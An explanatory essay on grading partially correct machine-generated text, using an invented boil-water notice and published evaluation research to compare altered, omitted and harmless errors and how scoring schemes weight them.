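# Partial correctness in machine-generated text: grading an output when one crucial fact is wrong or missing

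## What it means for a text to be mostly right

A text is partially correct when most of its facts are right and at least one is wrong or missing. This problem often comes up with language models because much of their work starts from another text. A person gives the model a source text, and the model produces a new text, the output. A grader can then compare the two to check how much of the source is in the output.

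Such outputs come in four kinds. A translation carries the source text into another language. *Mountain View pilots AI translation services at public meetings* (Margaretten, 2026) reports that the California city is testing a service that lets residents follow council meetings in more than 60 languages. A summary keeps the main points in fewer words. A simplified text keeps the content and makes it easier to read, as when a model rewrites medical prose for patients. An answer contains only what somebody asked for. *Cities are giving their AI chatbots a new dimension* (Quinlan, 2026) describes cities that connect chatbots to their mapping systems so that residents can ask about places.

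Chatbots may next be used to write official warnings. People struggle to write good ones, and *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) considers whether chatbots could help. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is warier, at least about translation. In its guidance for writers of drinking-water notices, it recommends professional translators or community partners and advises against "online dictionaries or other computer software".

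### Fluency and accuracy

An output can be judged separately on its fluency, which is how grammatical and natural it is, and its accuracy, which is how well it preserves the meaning of the source text. Translation researchers usually call accuracy "adequacy", and the pair of terms goes back to evaluation campaigns of the early 1990s, as Shayegh and Kazemi (2026) note in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*.

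Fluency and accuracy need different evidence. Someone who sees only the output can judge most of its fluency, but judging accuracy also requires the source, because a perfectly fluent translation can leave something out or change a name without any visible sign. In *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation*, Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) use this point to criticize the many automatic scoring methods that compare a translation with a reference, a version a human translator made earlier, without using the source. A reference is only one acceptable rendering and may contain mistakes, and an output that repeats those mistakes will score well. The argument is strong for an official notice, because the public has to act on what the authority wrote, even if an earlier translator rendered it differently.

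The grader may be a person or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's output. Its verdict can be a numerical score, a label, a ranking, a preference for one output over another, or a written explanation, according to *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026).

Some instructions for judge models separate fluency from accuracy. In *CARE* (2026), the judge scores a simplified text from 0 to 100 on one aspect at a time. It must ignore differences in meaning when scoring fluency, and ignore fluency when scoring meaning unless the wording changes the sense. A fluent sentence with the wrong date should therefore get full marks for fluency, so the fluency score doesn't show whether the date is right.

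Other schemes score more aspects of quality separately and then combine the scores. In *Enhancing Accessibility of Medical Texts through Large Language Model-Driven Plain Language Adaptation* (2026), human graders gave one system about 0.95 for accuracy, 0.95 for completeness, 0.97 for simplicity and 0.67 for brevity, for an average of 0.89. A reader who saw only the average might suspect medical errors, although the system lost most of its points for wordiness.

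### A notice with ten facts

Consider an invented case. A city sends a boil-water notice to 10,000 households, 300 of them with infants:

> City Water Department: A water main has burst. From 6 p.m. today, homes north of the river must boil tap water before drinking it. Keep the water at a rolling boil for one minute. Use bottled water for infant formula. Tap water is safe for washing. For questions, call 555-0100. The next update will be at noon tomorrow.

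A machine then rewrites the notice three times, and each version goes wrong in one place.

| Fact | Source text | Error in an output |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | City Water Department | |
| Cause | a burst main | Output C: a pump failure |
| Area | north of the river | Output A: south of the river |
| Start time | 6 p.m. today | |
| Main instruction | boil water before drinking | |
| Boiling time | one minute | |
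| Infant formula | use bottled water | Output B: line missing |
| Washing | safe | |
| Phone number | 555-0100 | |
| Next update | noon tomorrow | |

All three outputs read smoothly and keep nine of the ten facts, but their effects are very different. A household north of the river that relies on output A will see no reason to boil its water. Output B makes no difference to most households, but it leaves the 300 with infants with only the general instruction about drinking water. Some of those parents will mix formula with boiled tap water, which the city did not want. Others may not think of mixing formula as "drinking" and will use water straight from the tap. Output C is harmless because households boil their water for one minute whether a main burst or a pump failed.

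The notice is shorter than most real ones but otherwise ordinary. *Boil-water advisory issued for Southwest Atlanta and 3 other cities* (Williams, 2026) reports on an advisory with much the same contents: the issuing department, a cause, the areas, an instruction to boil water for one minute and a separate mention of baby food. *The Required Elements of Public Notice for Public Water Systems*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), also lists ten required elements, though not the same ten. They include the contaminant, the possible health effects and a request to pass the notice on, all of which are missing from the invented city's notice.

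The city's advice is mostly standard too. According to CDC's *Drinking Water Advisories*, one minute at a rolling boil is enough below 6,500 feet, and handwashing with tap water and soap is often fine. The invented city is stricter about powdered formula, accepting only bottled water, while CDC also lets parents use boiled tap water. For this example, the city's instruction counts as correct.

### Counting facts

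In grading, a fact is the smallest piece of information in a text that can be right or wrong on its own. *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* (2026) defines a "factoid" in nearly the same way and allows no partial credit. A factoid in the output either matches one in the correct answer or it doesn't, so "south of the river" gets no credit if the correct answer is "north of the river".

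A score such as "nine out of ten" always depends a little on how the grader splits the text into facts. *Molecular Facts* (2024) notes that researchers rarely define rigorously what counts as one fact, and cites a comparison in which one splitting method found about 20 facts per biography and another about 33. The notice in ABC7 Los Angeles' *Boil-water notice issued for part of Koreatown after E. coli detected* (2026) covered two blocks between four named streets, which a grader could count as one fact or four. Suppose the invented notice gave its area in the same way and an output got one street wrong. The output would lose a tenth of its facts if the grader counted the area as one fact, and a thirteenth if the grader counted each street, though the same neighbours would be misinformed either way.

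A fact from the source can be altered in the output, like the area in output A and the cause in output C, or omitted, like the formula line in output B. Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, call these substitution and deletion. In their examples, substitution turns a shelter with 100 cats into one with 200, and deletion shortens "Yesterday I bought a bagel" to "I bought it".

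Devaraj and colleagues also count insertions, which are pieces of information in the output that are not in the source. An insertion can be hard to notice. Gain and colleagues give the example "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where the proposal could be either man's. A translation that makes the proposal Mohan's has added a fact. Outputs A, B and C add nothing beyond the errors in the table.

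These terms describe what happened to the fact. They leave open what the error does to a reader, and should, because many different errors can mislead. For this reason, *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) dropped the codes for misleading content that it had at first included among its error types, treating "misleading" as a consequence of an error more than a type of it. Outputs A and C both contain an alteration and differ only in its consequences. To record such differences, many graders also give each error a severity, usually minor, major or critical.

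Two measures turn the count into a score. Precision is the share of the output's facts that are correct. Recall is the share of the required facts that the output contains correctly. Output A contains ten facts, nine of them right, so its precision is 9/10. It also has nine of the ten required facts, so its recall is 9/10. Output C has the same precision and recall. Output B contains only nine facts, all of them right, so its precision is 9/9 and its recall is 9/10. A grader who checked only precision would miss output B's omission. Any formula based only on precision and recall gives outputs A and C the same score, even though A is dangerous and C is harmless.

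Which facts are required depends on the kind of output. A translation of the notice needs all ten facts. For an answer to a question, the method in *Skill-based Agentic Evaluation for Real-time Data Science Tasks* keeps only the facts in the correct answer that bear on the question, so a resident who asks about showering does not need the name of the issuer. For brief alerts, CDC asks for the action to take, the location, contact information and where to learn more. A text-message summary that follows this guidance could leave out the burst main without losing recall. The choice of required facts therefore partly determines the grade. Outputs A, B and C are graded against all ten.

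### Garbled, clumsy and invented text

Partial correctness is easy to confuse with other ways a text can be bad. Sudoh, Takahashi and Nakamura (2021), in *Is this translation error critical?*, distinguish some of these with three failed translations of the sentence "It is not our duty to remain at his sides". One is about a man who bought bags at a duty-free store, and another is a jumble, "Not is to duty remain it sides his at." Both are obviously wrong. The third, "It is our duty to remain at his sides", omits only the word "not" but means the opposite.

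The boil-water notice could fail in the same ways. If its words were in random order, a household would learn only that it should call the city. A wholly invented version might announce a power cut in another town, in excellent prose, and contain none of the ten facts. Poor style is a different kind of failure. "The water of the tap, one must to boil it one minute before the drinking" is painful to read but gets the instruction and the boiling time right. A notice written this way throughout could keep all ten facts, so it should lose marks only for fluency.

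Human graders do not always penalize these failures in proportion to the harm they could do, and can be harsher on text that is obviously bad than on text that could mislead a reader. Sudoh and colleagues had three annotators label 9,280 machine translations from the 2015–2017 rounds of an annual translation-metrics competition. They then compared the labels with scores that other people had already given the same sentences on a 100-point scale, adjusted so that zero is roughly the average. By one annotator's labels, the average score was −0.99 for sentences unrelated to the reference, −0.65 for incomprehensible sentences, −0.45 for sentences that could cause a serious misunderstanding, and −0.37 for sentences that contradicted the reference.

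The averages for unrelated sentences and contradictions come from few cases, since these made up only about half a percent and 4 percent of the sample, respectively. Any two annotators also chose the same accuracy label less than 60 percent of the time. Still, the order of the four averages was the same for all three annotators.

Garbled text has also become rarer as models have improved. When Devaraj and colleagues tested simplification systems on news sentences, annotators marked roughly 27 percent of the output of one older system, EditNTS, as gibberish, compared with under 2 percent for T5, an early model first trained on large amounts of general text. The remaining errors increasingly appear in text that reads well, where people are less likely to look for them.

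Outputs A, B and C are all mostly right. A grader who counts facts would give each of them nine out of ten. A water engineer would probably let output C through but stop A and B from reaching any household.

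## What makes a fact crucial

An engineer who stops outputs A and B but lets C through treats some facts as crucial and others as peripheral. Most graders are not water engineers, so they need a rule for telling the two apart. The rule can be based on the type of content, what the reader wanted to know, the harm an error could cause, or the decisions it would change.

### Types of content

The simplest rule is a list of things that a text must not get wrong. In 2021 WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, ran a competition in which systems had to predict whether a translated sentence contained a critical error. The professional translators who labelled the data worked from five categories. Specia, in *Critical error categories and examples*, illustrates them by putting the faulty translations back into English:

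| Category | Source text | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, times, units and dates | "The meeting is at 8am" | "The meeting is at 8pm" |
| Negation and sentiment | "Don't buy this product!" | "Do buy this product!" |
| Names | "LG releases new smartphone" | "Samsung releases new smartphone" |
| Health and safety | "Wash your hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" | "Shake hands, or you will catch the coronavirus" |
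| Toxicity | "You're a band of brothers" | the same, with an insult for "brothers" |

Omissions count too. If the sentence about the coronavirus comes out as just "You will catch the coronavirus", the reader loses a safety instruction. *A Taxonomy and Study of Critical Errors in Machine Translation* (Al Sharou and Specia, 2022) later added two categories, one for instructions that no longer lead to the intended result and one for any other critical change of meaning.

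The list gives the right verdict on all three outputs, but it depends heavily on the health and safety category. Output A replaces "north" with "south", which is not a number or a negation, and hardly a name. Output B omits an ordinary sentence about formula. A program that compared only the numbers, names and negations in the source and the output would pass both. The two errors are critical because they put readers at risk, so this category sorts errors by their consequences rather than their content.

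Sorting errors by content also catches harmless ones. If an output told households to boil their water for three minutes when the city had written one, a health instruction would contain a wrong number, but the error would only waste some gas. One of Al Sharou and Specia's examples of a critical number error is not much worse. Someone complained online that another user's signature was "two and a half times" the permitted length, and the Arabic translation changed this to double, but the signature needs shortening either way. Specia does exempt correct conversions, so 0 Celsius may become 32 Fahrenheit.

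A wrong noun can reverse a whole message. In another of Specia's examples, a reviewer strongly recommends throwing a product "in your garbage", but the translation says "in your basket", which turns a warning into an endorsement. Specia classifies this as a sentiment error, but nobody could have put "garbage" on a list of risky words in advance. The categories help a grader decide where to look first, but the grader still has to judge whether an error found there matters.

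### What the reader asked

When a text answers a question, a grader can use the question to decide which facts matter. This idea comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions* (Voorhees, 2003) describes a pilot in which an assessor listed each question's "nuggets", facts that a response either contains or lacks. The assessor then marked as vital the nuggets that a good answer had to include. Later evaluations called the others "okay", and Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006) describe these as worthwhile but not essential.

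For the question "Who is Christopher Reeve?", the assessor listed six nuggets and marked three as vital: his acting, his accident, and his treatment. One system mentioned the acting and the accident but not the treatment, so its recall was 2/3. It also mentioned his activism, an optional nugget, which did not affect its recall. Voorhees calls this a "don't care" condition.

The labels are still in use. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes Voorhees's definitions and bases its method on them. In *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025), NIST assessors write up to 20 nuggets per query by hand and label their importance. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) built automatic metrics that use only the vital facts.

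Which facts in the boil-water notice are crucial depends on what the reader wants to know. A resident who asks "Do I have to boil my water?" needs the area, the start time and the main instruction. Output A fails because it gets the area wrong, while B and C pass. A parent who asks which water to use for formula will find no answer in output B. If someone asks what caused the problem, output C fails, although the worst result is a mistaken belief about a pump.

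Getting a vital fact wrong can be harmless. Wanner and colleagues use the question of how many planets the solar system has. The answer "nine" gets the vital fact wrong, while an answer that says eight but mixes up the order of Earth and Venus makes only a peripheral error. This is a sensible way to grade the answers, even though neither mistake would harm anyone.

Crucial facts are harder still to identify in a translated notice, because it doesn't answer any one question. The grader has to imagine what readers would ask, and a grader without children may not think of infant formula.

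### Counting votes

Several people's judgements should be more reliable than one grader's imagination. The pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau developed for summaries in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), doesn't require anyone to say which facts are important. Several people summarize the same material, and each fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In one example, four people summarized news about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused, so that fact has a weight of 4. Three gave the year of the indictment, which has a weight of 3.

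To score a new summary, the grader adds up the weights of its facts and divides by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of facts. A fact has a weight of zero if none of the people mentioned it.

Suppose five residents each summarize the boil-water notice in five facts. The main instruction and the area appear in all five summaries, the start time in four, and the boiling time and the cause in three each. The remaining five facts, including the one about formula, appear in one each. These counts are the facts' weights, and they add up to 25. Output A loses the 5 points for the area and scores 20/25, or 0.80. Output C loses the 3 points for the cause and scores 22/25, or 0.88. Output B loses only 1 point and gets a perfect score of 24/24, because it has only nine facts and 24 is the most that nine facts can earn.

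This is fine when the task is to write a summary, since a good summary leaves out what few people would mention, but it is a bad way to find facts that are crucial to a minority. In the example, one of the five residents did think of formula. But only 3 percent of the households have infants, so a random panel of five would include no one from those households about 86 percent of the time.

A larger panel gives more stable weights. Nenkova and Passonneau found that they needed at least five summaries for reliable scores. One person's summary of news about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three other summaries but 0.52 against nine, partly because facts it had left out proved popular in the larger set. Dang and Lin, who studied a version of the method for nuggets in the 2006 TREC evaluation, also found that combining several assessors' votes made the results more stable. But even a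 panel of a thousand residents would give little weight to a fact that matters only to those with infants, because few residents have them.

### Harm

Translation guidelines often base an error's severity directly on its consequences. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) follows an industry guideline from Japan under which graders judge severity by whether the translation achieves its purpose and how much real-world impact the error may have. An error with little practical impact may not need a severity grade.

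Al Sharou and Specia's general definition of a critical error is similar, covering misleading translations with possible consequences for health, safety, the law, reputation, religion or money. Even content that few people would list as risky, such as a greeting, can lead to such an error. Al Sharou and Specia cite the case of a Palestinian worker whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them".

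This standard matches the engineer's verdict on all three outputs and makes A the worst, but the word "harm" leaves two questions unanswered.

Only the harm that an output adds by changing its source should count against it. Specia gives the example of a sentence that says it is safe to wander around Mexico City alone late at night. A faithful translation might get a reader hurt, but so might the source text, and Specia rightly doesn't count the translation as an error.

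The grader also has to decide whose harm to count. A household that drinks only bottled water can safely read output A. A grader who has a typical household in mind will pass output B.

### Decisions

Decision theory offers a way to state both points exactly. Let *m* be the source text and *m′* the output. Let *a(m)* be what a reader does after reading *m*, and let *s* be the true situation, including where the reader lives and whether there is an infant at home. *L(a, s)* is the loss from taking action *a* in situation *s*. The cost of the error to that reader is then

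L(a(m′), s) − L(a(m), s)

If the reader does the same thing after reading either text, as with Output C, the two terms are equal and the error does no harm, no matter how many words have changed.

To put numbers on outputs A and B, suppose that all 10,000 households live north of the river and would follow the city's notice exactly. Boiling the drinking water counts as 1 point of trouble for a household, and drinking it unboiled counts as 100 points of expected illness. Making formula counts as 1 point with bottled water, 11 with boiled tap water and 501 with water straight from the tap.

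After reading output A, all the households conclude that the notice does not apply to them. They drink their water unboiled, and each loses 100 − 1 = 99 points. The 300 households with infants also make formula with tap water and lose another 501 − 1 = 500 points, for a total of 599 each.

After reading output B, everyone still boils their drinking water. Suppose 200 of the families with infants make formula with boiled water and the other 100 use unboiled tap water. The first 200 families lose 10 points each and the other 100 lose 500 each, for a total of 52,000 points.

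| Output | Average cost over all 10,000 households | Average cost over the 300 with infants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 114 | 599 |
| B | 5.2 | 173 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

Averaged over all households, output B looks like a nuisance, about as bad as having to boil water five more times. For the 300 families with infants, it is worse than output A is for the average household. The points are invented, and different ones would change the totals, but output B would still harm only those families.

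This suggests that a fact is crucial if changing or omitting it would lead some intended readers to act differently, with serious consequences. A fact is peripheral if changing or omitting it would not affect what readers do. The area and the formula line are crucial, and the cause is peripheral. The definition includes "some" to account for the 300. Some facts fall between the two categories. For example, a household that boils its water for three minutes does act differently, but the consequences are trivial.

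Experiments can test whether an error changes decisions. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) asked people to make decisions based on machine translations with different kinds of errors, some of which distorted the meaning in a way that should affect the decision. Participants with little or no Spanish decided less accurately with these errors than with a correct translation. In the statistical model, their odds of a right decision fell to about a ninth. Participants with good Spanish did no worse, which fits the idea that how much an error matters depends on who reads it.

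The definition is hard to apply because the grader has to predict what people will do, and the split of 200 and 100 in the example was a guess. Some facts also matter only later. A wrong digit in the phone number changes nothing tonight for most households, but it could matter a great deal to a parent who has read output B and wants to ask about formula. So *a(m)* has to include everything a reader might go on to do, such as calling for help.

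The source text itself can also be wrong. If the city had written "north" by mistake and the burst main had really affected the south, output A would protect people, and the harm from its error would be negative. A grader of translations should still mark the error, because the output was right only by chance and the same kind of error can't be expected to help again. The formula measures how much a change matters, but the grader still needs the source to decide whether there was a change.

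Finally, somebody has to specify the intended readers, because which facts are crucial depends on them. For simplified texts, *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor, 2025) treats a text as a set of facts. An output has a "loss of informative content" if it omits a fact from the source that is important for the purpose of the simplification. Technical details of a scientific paper, for example, might be dispensable in a version for language learners but crucial in one meant to help non-experts understand the research. Similarly, the formula line could be left out of a version of the notice for a student dormitory, but not out of one for a maternity ward.

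### Do graders agree?

A definition of a crucial fact is of little use if two graders who apply it pick out different facts. Simple agreement rates can be misleading, because two graders who both call most facts crucial will often agree by chance. Researchers therefore usually report Cohen's kappa, (p − e) / (1 − e), where p is the share of items on which the graders agree and e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each grade. A kappa of 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree.

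In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined how consistently models grade the importance of facts in clinical notes that AI systems write from medical consultations. The paper is mainly about whether judge models can detect missing facts, but this first required knowing how much each fact mattered. Two models graded 171 details as critical, supporting or peripheral, without a written rubric. They agreed on 66 percent of the details, but kappa was only 0.177. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 59 percent agreement. The disagreement was also mostly in one direction. Of the 52 details that one model graded as supporting, the other graded 37 as critical.

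Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with examples and a fixed order of questions. An error is critical if it would plausibly lead a competent family doctor, or the next clinician to read the note, to do something different. It is also critical if it removes a safety net or creates a hidden risk, for instance by leaving out an allergy. An error that only weakens the note as a record is supporting, and any other error is peripheral. A grader torn between two grades picks the lower one. The question about what the clinician would do is close to the decision-based definition, and the question about safety nets covers facts that, like the phone number, may matter only later.

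With the rubric, two models reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details. The improvement is real but probably smaller than it looks, because other things changed too, as Fox and colleagues disclose. The models without the rubric were successive generations of one family, while those with it came from different families and graded a different set of details. When the researchers added the rubric to the original, harder design, kappa was between 0.50 and 0.56, which is the fairer figure to compare with 0.177.

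The rubric also made the models stricter. One model family labeled 51 percent of 472 details critical without the rubric and 64 percent with it. Greater agreement doesn't show that the stricter grades are right, so the researchers brought in clinicians.

A physician who co-wrote the study graded 20 facts without seeing the models' grades, matching them on 14 and differing by one grade on the other six. An independent clinician graded 12 errors from a related audit, matching the rubric-based grade on nine and differing by one grade on the other three. The samples are small, and the physician had helped to design what was being tested. The results suggest that the rubric gets people to within one grade of each other. But one grade can decide whether a note passes, and the physician agreed with only three of the models' seven "critical" grades.

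Translators have also disagreed about which errors are critical. For the 2021 competition, three professionals labelled each of 10,000 translations per task, and their agreement was low. Al Sharou and Specia repeated the exercise on a smaller scale, with 100 sentences, three target languages and three translators for each language. The average kappa for whether a sentence contained any critical error was 0.833 for Chinese, 0.752 for Italian and 0.706 for Arabic. The average kappa for the type of error was lower, at 0.624, 0.548 and 0.424 respectively.

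Those are good figures, but they are little evidence about errors in dates or doses. Al Sharou and Specia chose the sentences by hand from online comments, many of them abusive, and most of the critical errors concerned offensive language. The translators averaged less than one safety error and less than one number error per hundred sentences in every language. Two of the Chinese translators may also have worked together, against instructions.

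Some disagreements remained because translators marked breaches of grammar or style as critical, against the guidelines, or didn't check the source when the translation sounded fluent. Training seems to have helped. For Italian, the translator who attended the training and the one who asked for clarification reached a kappa of 0.906 with each other, but neither got above 0.7 with the third, who had only the written guidelines.

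Agreement was worse for simplified scientific texts. Vendeville and colleagues had five people label the same 104 examples. For errors of information and of simplification, a category that includes the loss of important content, the group's kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.26. One annotator was consistent on only 56 percent of the examples that appeared twice. Vendeville and colleagues accept that these errors will need better definitions, based on what each audience needs.

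How much disagreement between assessors matters depends on what the grades are for. In Voorhees's pilot, two assessors drew up separate lists of nuggets. They gave the best system average scores of 0.688 and 0.757, but ranked the eight systems in almost the same order. That agreement is enough for choosing a system, but not for deciding whether to send a particular notice, where a disagreement over a single fact can change the verdict.

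The clinical rubric has an advantage here because it specifies one reader, so every grader has to ask what a doctor would do. A rubric for public notices would have to list several readers and ask what each would do: a household north of the river, a household south of it, and a parent with an infant. A grader who works through that list will consider the parent and reject output B, even if they would not otherwise have thought of formula.

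## Altered facts and missing facts

Output A gives the wrong area and output B leaves out the line about formula, so readers of either one lack a crucial fact. Scoring schemes often deduct more for a wrong fact than for a missing one. The reasons for this are good, but they are weaker for an official notice than for most other texts.

To tell the errors apart, a grader can turn each fact in the source into a question, such as "Which homes must boil their water?", and look for the answer in the output. If the answer is different, the machine altered the fact, and if there is no answer, it omitted the fact. The output may also add information on a point the source doesn't cover. Such an addition is misleading if it would lead some intended readers to act differently, with serious consequences. For example, adding "Boiling kills germs" to the notice would be harmless and perhaps useful, but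 adding "Filtered water does not need boiling" would be misleading.

Vendeville and colleagues write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. In this notation, the source contains (boil order, covers, homes north of the river), but Output A has (boil order, covers, homes south of the river) instead. An alteration is therefore both an omission and a false addition, so it lowers both recall and precision.

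### Between altered and missing

A machine can also make a fact vague. For *INFOLOSSQA* (Trienes, Joseph and colleagues, 2024), linguistics students compared 104 abstracts of medical trials with simplified versions by GPT-4. They wrote a question about each lost piece of information that a patient might want, 1,000 questions in all. Of these, 74.1 percent were about information that GPT-4 had made too vague, and the rest were about information that it had deleted. One abstract, for example, reported that an exercise improved the function of an artery in the arm. GPT-4 wrote that the exercise improved "arm function", which a patient could easily take to mean a stronger arm.

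A grader can classify a vague fact by asking whether it must be true if the source is true. Suppose the source is "Homes north of the river must boil their water." Then "Some homes must boil their water" has to be true, so it is a partial omission. "All homes must boil their water" could be false, so it is an alteration. Vendeville and colleagues call this kind of alteration overgeneralization, and their annotators marked it in 11.5 percent of 2,659 annotations of simplified scientific sentences.

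Deleting a few words can also alter a fact. Devaraj and colleagues give the example of a licence that lets people add short passages to a list of cover texts "in the Modified Version". A simplified sentence left out those four words, and so seemed to allow the same additions to the unmodified version, which the licence implicitly forbids. They label this a deletion because words are missing, but for a reader it is also an alteration because the remaining sentence is false.

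Sometimes an output contains both the right and the wrong version of a fact, such as "north of the river" in the heading and "south of the river" below it. Whether the right version earns any credit depends on what "partly correct" is supposed to mean. Such contradictions were rare in Vendeville and colleagues' data (23 of 2,659 annotations), but a single sentence has less room for them than a long notice.

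Finally, a fact that seems to be missing may have moved elsewhere in the text. Devaraj and colleagues found this in Newsela, a collection of news articles that professional editors had rewritten for easier reading. The editors worked on whole articles and sometimes moved a fact to a neighbouring sentence, so annotators who compared one sentence at a time recorded a deletion. A grader should therefore search the whole output before marking an omission. If output B had the formula advice at the end, it would have omitted nothing, although a parent who stopped reading early would still miss it.

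### The case for leniency

The simplest argument for treating an omission as the lesser fault is that it adds no falsehood, so every sentence in output B is true. Philosophers have long made a similar distinction between lying and keeping quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants the listener to believe. Under this definition, a person who makes no statement cannot lie, so "lies of omission" are not lies.

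In practice, a missing fact is also easier for readers to remedy than an altered one. In the encyclopedia's example, not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. Someone who doesn't know can look it up, but someone who believes it is Riga sees no need to. Similarly, a parent who sees that the notice doesn't mention formula can call 555-0100, but a household north of the river that reads output A has no reason to call.

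The practical argument works only if the parent notices the gap, and most parents probably won't.

### Misleading by silence

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) explains why leaving something out can mislead. Conversation is cooperative, and people expect each other to follow certain maxims. The first maxim of quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required". Listeners rely on it to work out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Suppose a teacher recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that his English is excellent and his attendance regular. The reader will conclude that the student is no good at philosophy, although the teacher never wrote that.

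A parent can reason about output B in the same way. The Water Department knows which uses of tap water are unsafe and wants residents to know too. Since it mentioned washing, it would surely have mentioned formula if formula needed special treatment. The parent therefore concludes that boiled tap water is good enough, which is wrong even though each step is reasonable. The line about washing makes this mistake more likely, because a notice that covers one special case seems to cover them all.

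The teacher wants the reader to notice what is missing, but nobody wants the reader of output B to notice the omission. That makes output B closer to what Grice calls violating a maxim "quietly and unostentatiously", which he notes may mislead.

Parents don't know that a machine altered the city's text and dropped the line about formula. They reason about what the city would have told them, and end up with the same false belief as if the city had left the line out itself. This happens even though nobody implied anything about formula in Grice's sense, since his theory is about what speakers mean and the city did write the line.

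Philosophers who deny that silence can be a lie generally accept that it can deceive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a broad account by Chisholm and Feehan, in which letting someone acquire a false belief, or even remain without a true one, counts as deception. Others object that a person who lacks a true belief is ignorant rather than deceived. Many hold that deception must be intentional and use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent, so "mislead" is the better word for what a faulty translation does.

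The line between false belief and ignorance matters less for grading than for philosophy. In the earlier estimate of the harm from output B, the families who used boiled tap water may well have drawn the false conclusion above. Many of those who used untreated water may never have connected the notice with formula, which would make them ignorant rather than mistaken, yet they suffered nearly all the harm. PhilPapers' *lying vs misleading* also notes a dispute about whether lying is worse than misleading someone with true statements, but that is mostly a question about how much to blame a speaker, and a grader needs to know what happens to the reader.

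With the same invented costs, a grader can compare an omission and two alterations of the same fact, assuming that families follow whatever they read:

| Formula line in the output | What the 300 families use | Total cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, as in output B | 200 boiled tap water, 100 untreated tap water | 52,000 |
| "Tap water is safe for infant formula" | untreated tap water | 150,000 |
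| "Use boiled tap water for infant formula" | boiled tap water | 3,000 |

One alteration does nearly three times as much harm as the omission, and the other does about a seventeenth as much harm as the omission. Any rule that always treats alterations as worse than omissions, or the reverse, will misgrade some errors.

### How GAMUT prices the difference

Most scoring schemes use fixed penalties because a grader can't estimate the consequences of every error. GAMUT, a benchmark from Meta, has unusually explicit ones. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes its 1,813 questions, which people wearing smart glasses might ask about what they see. Each question comes with a checklist of about 15 items that a good answer should cover. A judge model marks each item as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. For example, if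 the right engine size is 269 cubic inches, "268.5" meets the requirement, "between 250 and 300" partly meets it, and "340" contradicts it. If the answer doesn't mention engine size, the judge marks the item as missing.

The score for a group of items is

s = (M + λP + μC) / (M + P + S + |μ|C)

where M, P, S and C are the numbers of items met, partly met, missing and contradicted. Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.5 and μ to −2. An item that is met therefore earns 1 point, a partly met item 0.5, and a missing item 0, while a contradicted item costs 2 points. A contradicted item also counts as two items in the denominator, which keeps the score between −1 and 1.

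Outputs A and C each have nine of the boil-water notice's ten facts right and one contradicted. If all ten facts form one group, each of these outputs scores (9 − 2) / (9 + 2) = 7/11, or about 0.64. Output B has nine facts right and one missing, so it scores 0.9. An output with three missing facts would score 0.7, and one with four would score 0.6, so a single contradiction lowers the score more than three omissions here but less than four.

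Chen and colleagues chose these values so that a cautious answer would score higher than a confident but wrong one. In their results, Gemini 2.5 Pro met 52.1 percent of the checklist items and Claude Opus 4.8 met only 45.3 percent, but Opus got the higher overall score, 53.1 to 51.8. This was partly because Opus contradicted 2.6 percent of the items, compared with Gemini's 5.9 percent.

That is a sensible reward for an assistant answering from what it knows, since it should leave out an engine size it doesn't know. But a machine translating a notice has the formula line in the source, so caution doesn't justify leaving it out.

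A single group also treats the wrong cause in output C as far worse than the missing formula line in output B. GAMUT reduces this problem by sorting the items into three tiers: content that a correct answer must contain, content that makes it more useful, and background. It scores each tier separately and weights the results 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose a grader puts the area, start time, main instruction, boiling time and formula line in the top tier. Washing, the phone number and the next update go in the middle tier, and the issuer and cause in the bottom one. The scores are then:

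| Output | One tier | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|
| A (wrong area) | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| B (formula line missing) | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| C (wrong cause) | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The tiers separate the dangerous alteration from the harmless one, but output B still scores slightly higher than output C. Moving the next update to the bottom tier would raise C to 0.90 and reverse the order, so their ranking depends on which tier the grader chooses for a fact that neither output got wrong.

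GAMUT also has no separate penalty for additions. If a question asks for dishes that use some ingredient, naming a dish that isn't on the checklist "neither helps nor hurts". An added falsehood loses points only if it contradicts an item on the list. Google researchers did penalize additions in a scheme they used to improve a text simplifier. The scheme, described in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), deducts 2 points for a missing claim, 1 for a loss of detail, 4 for a false addition, and between 1 and 4 for a distortion. The weights reflect the researchers' own sense of how serious each error is. Output B would lose 2 points. Output C would lose 4 if the judge treated the wrong cause as a loss of factuality.

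### What simplified texts lose

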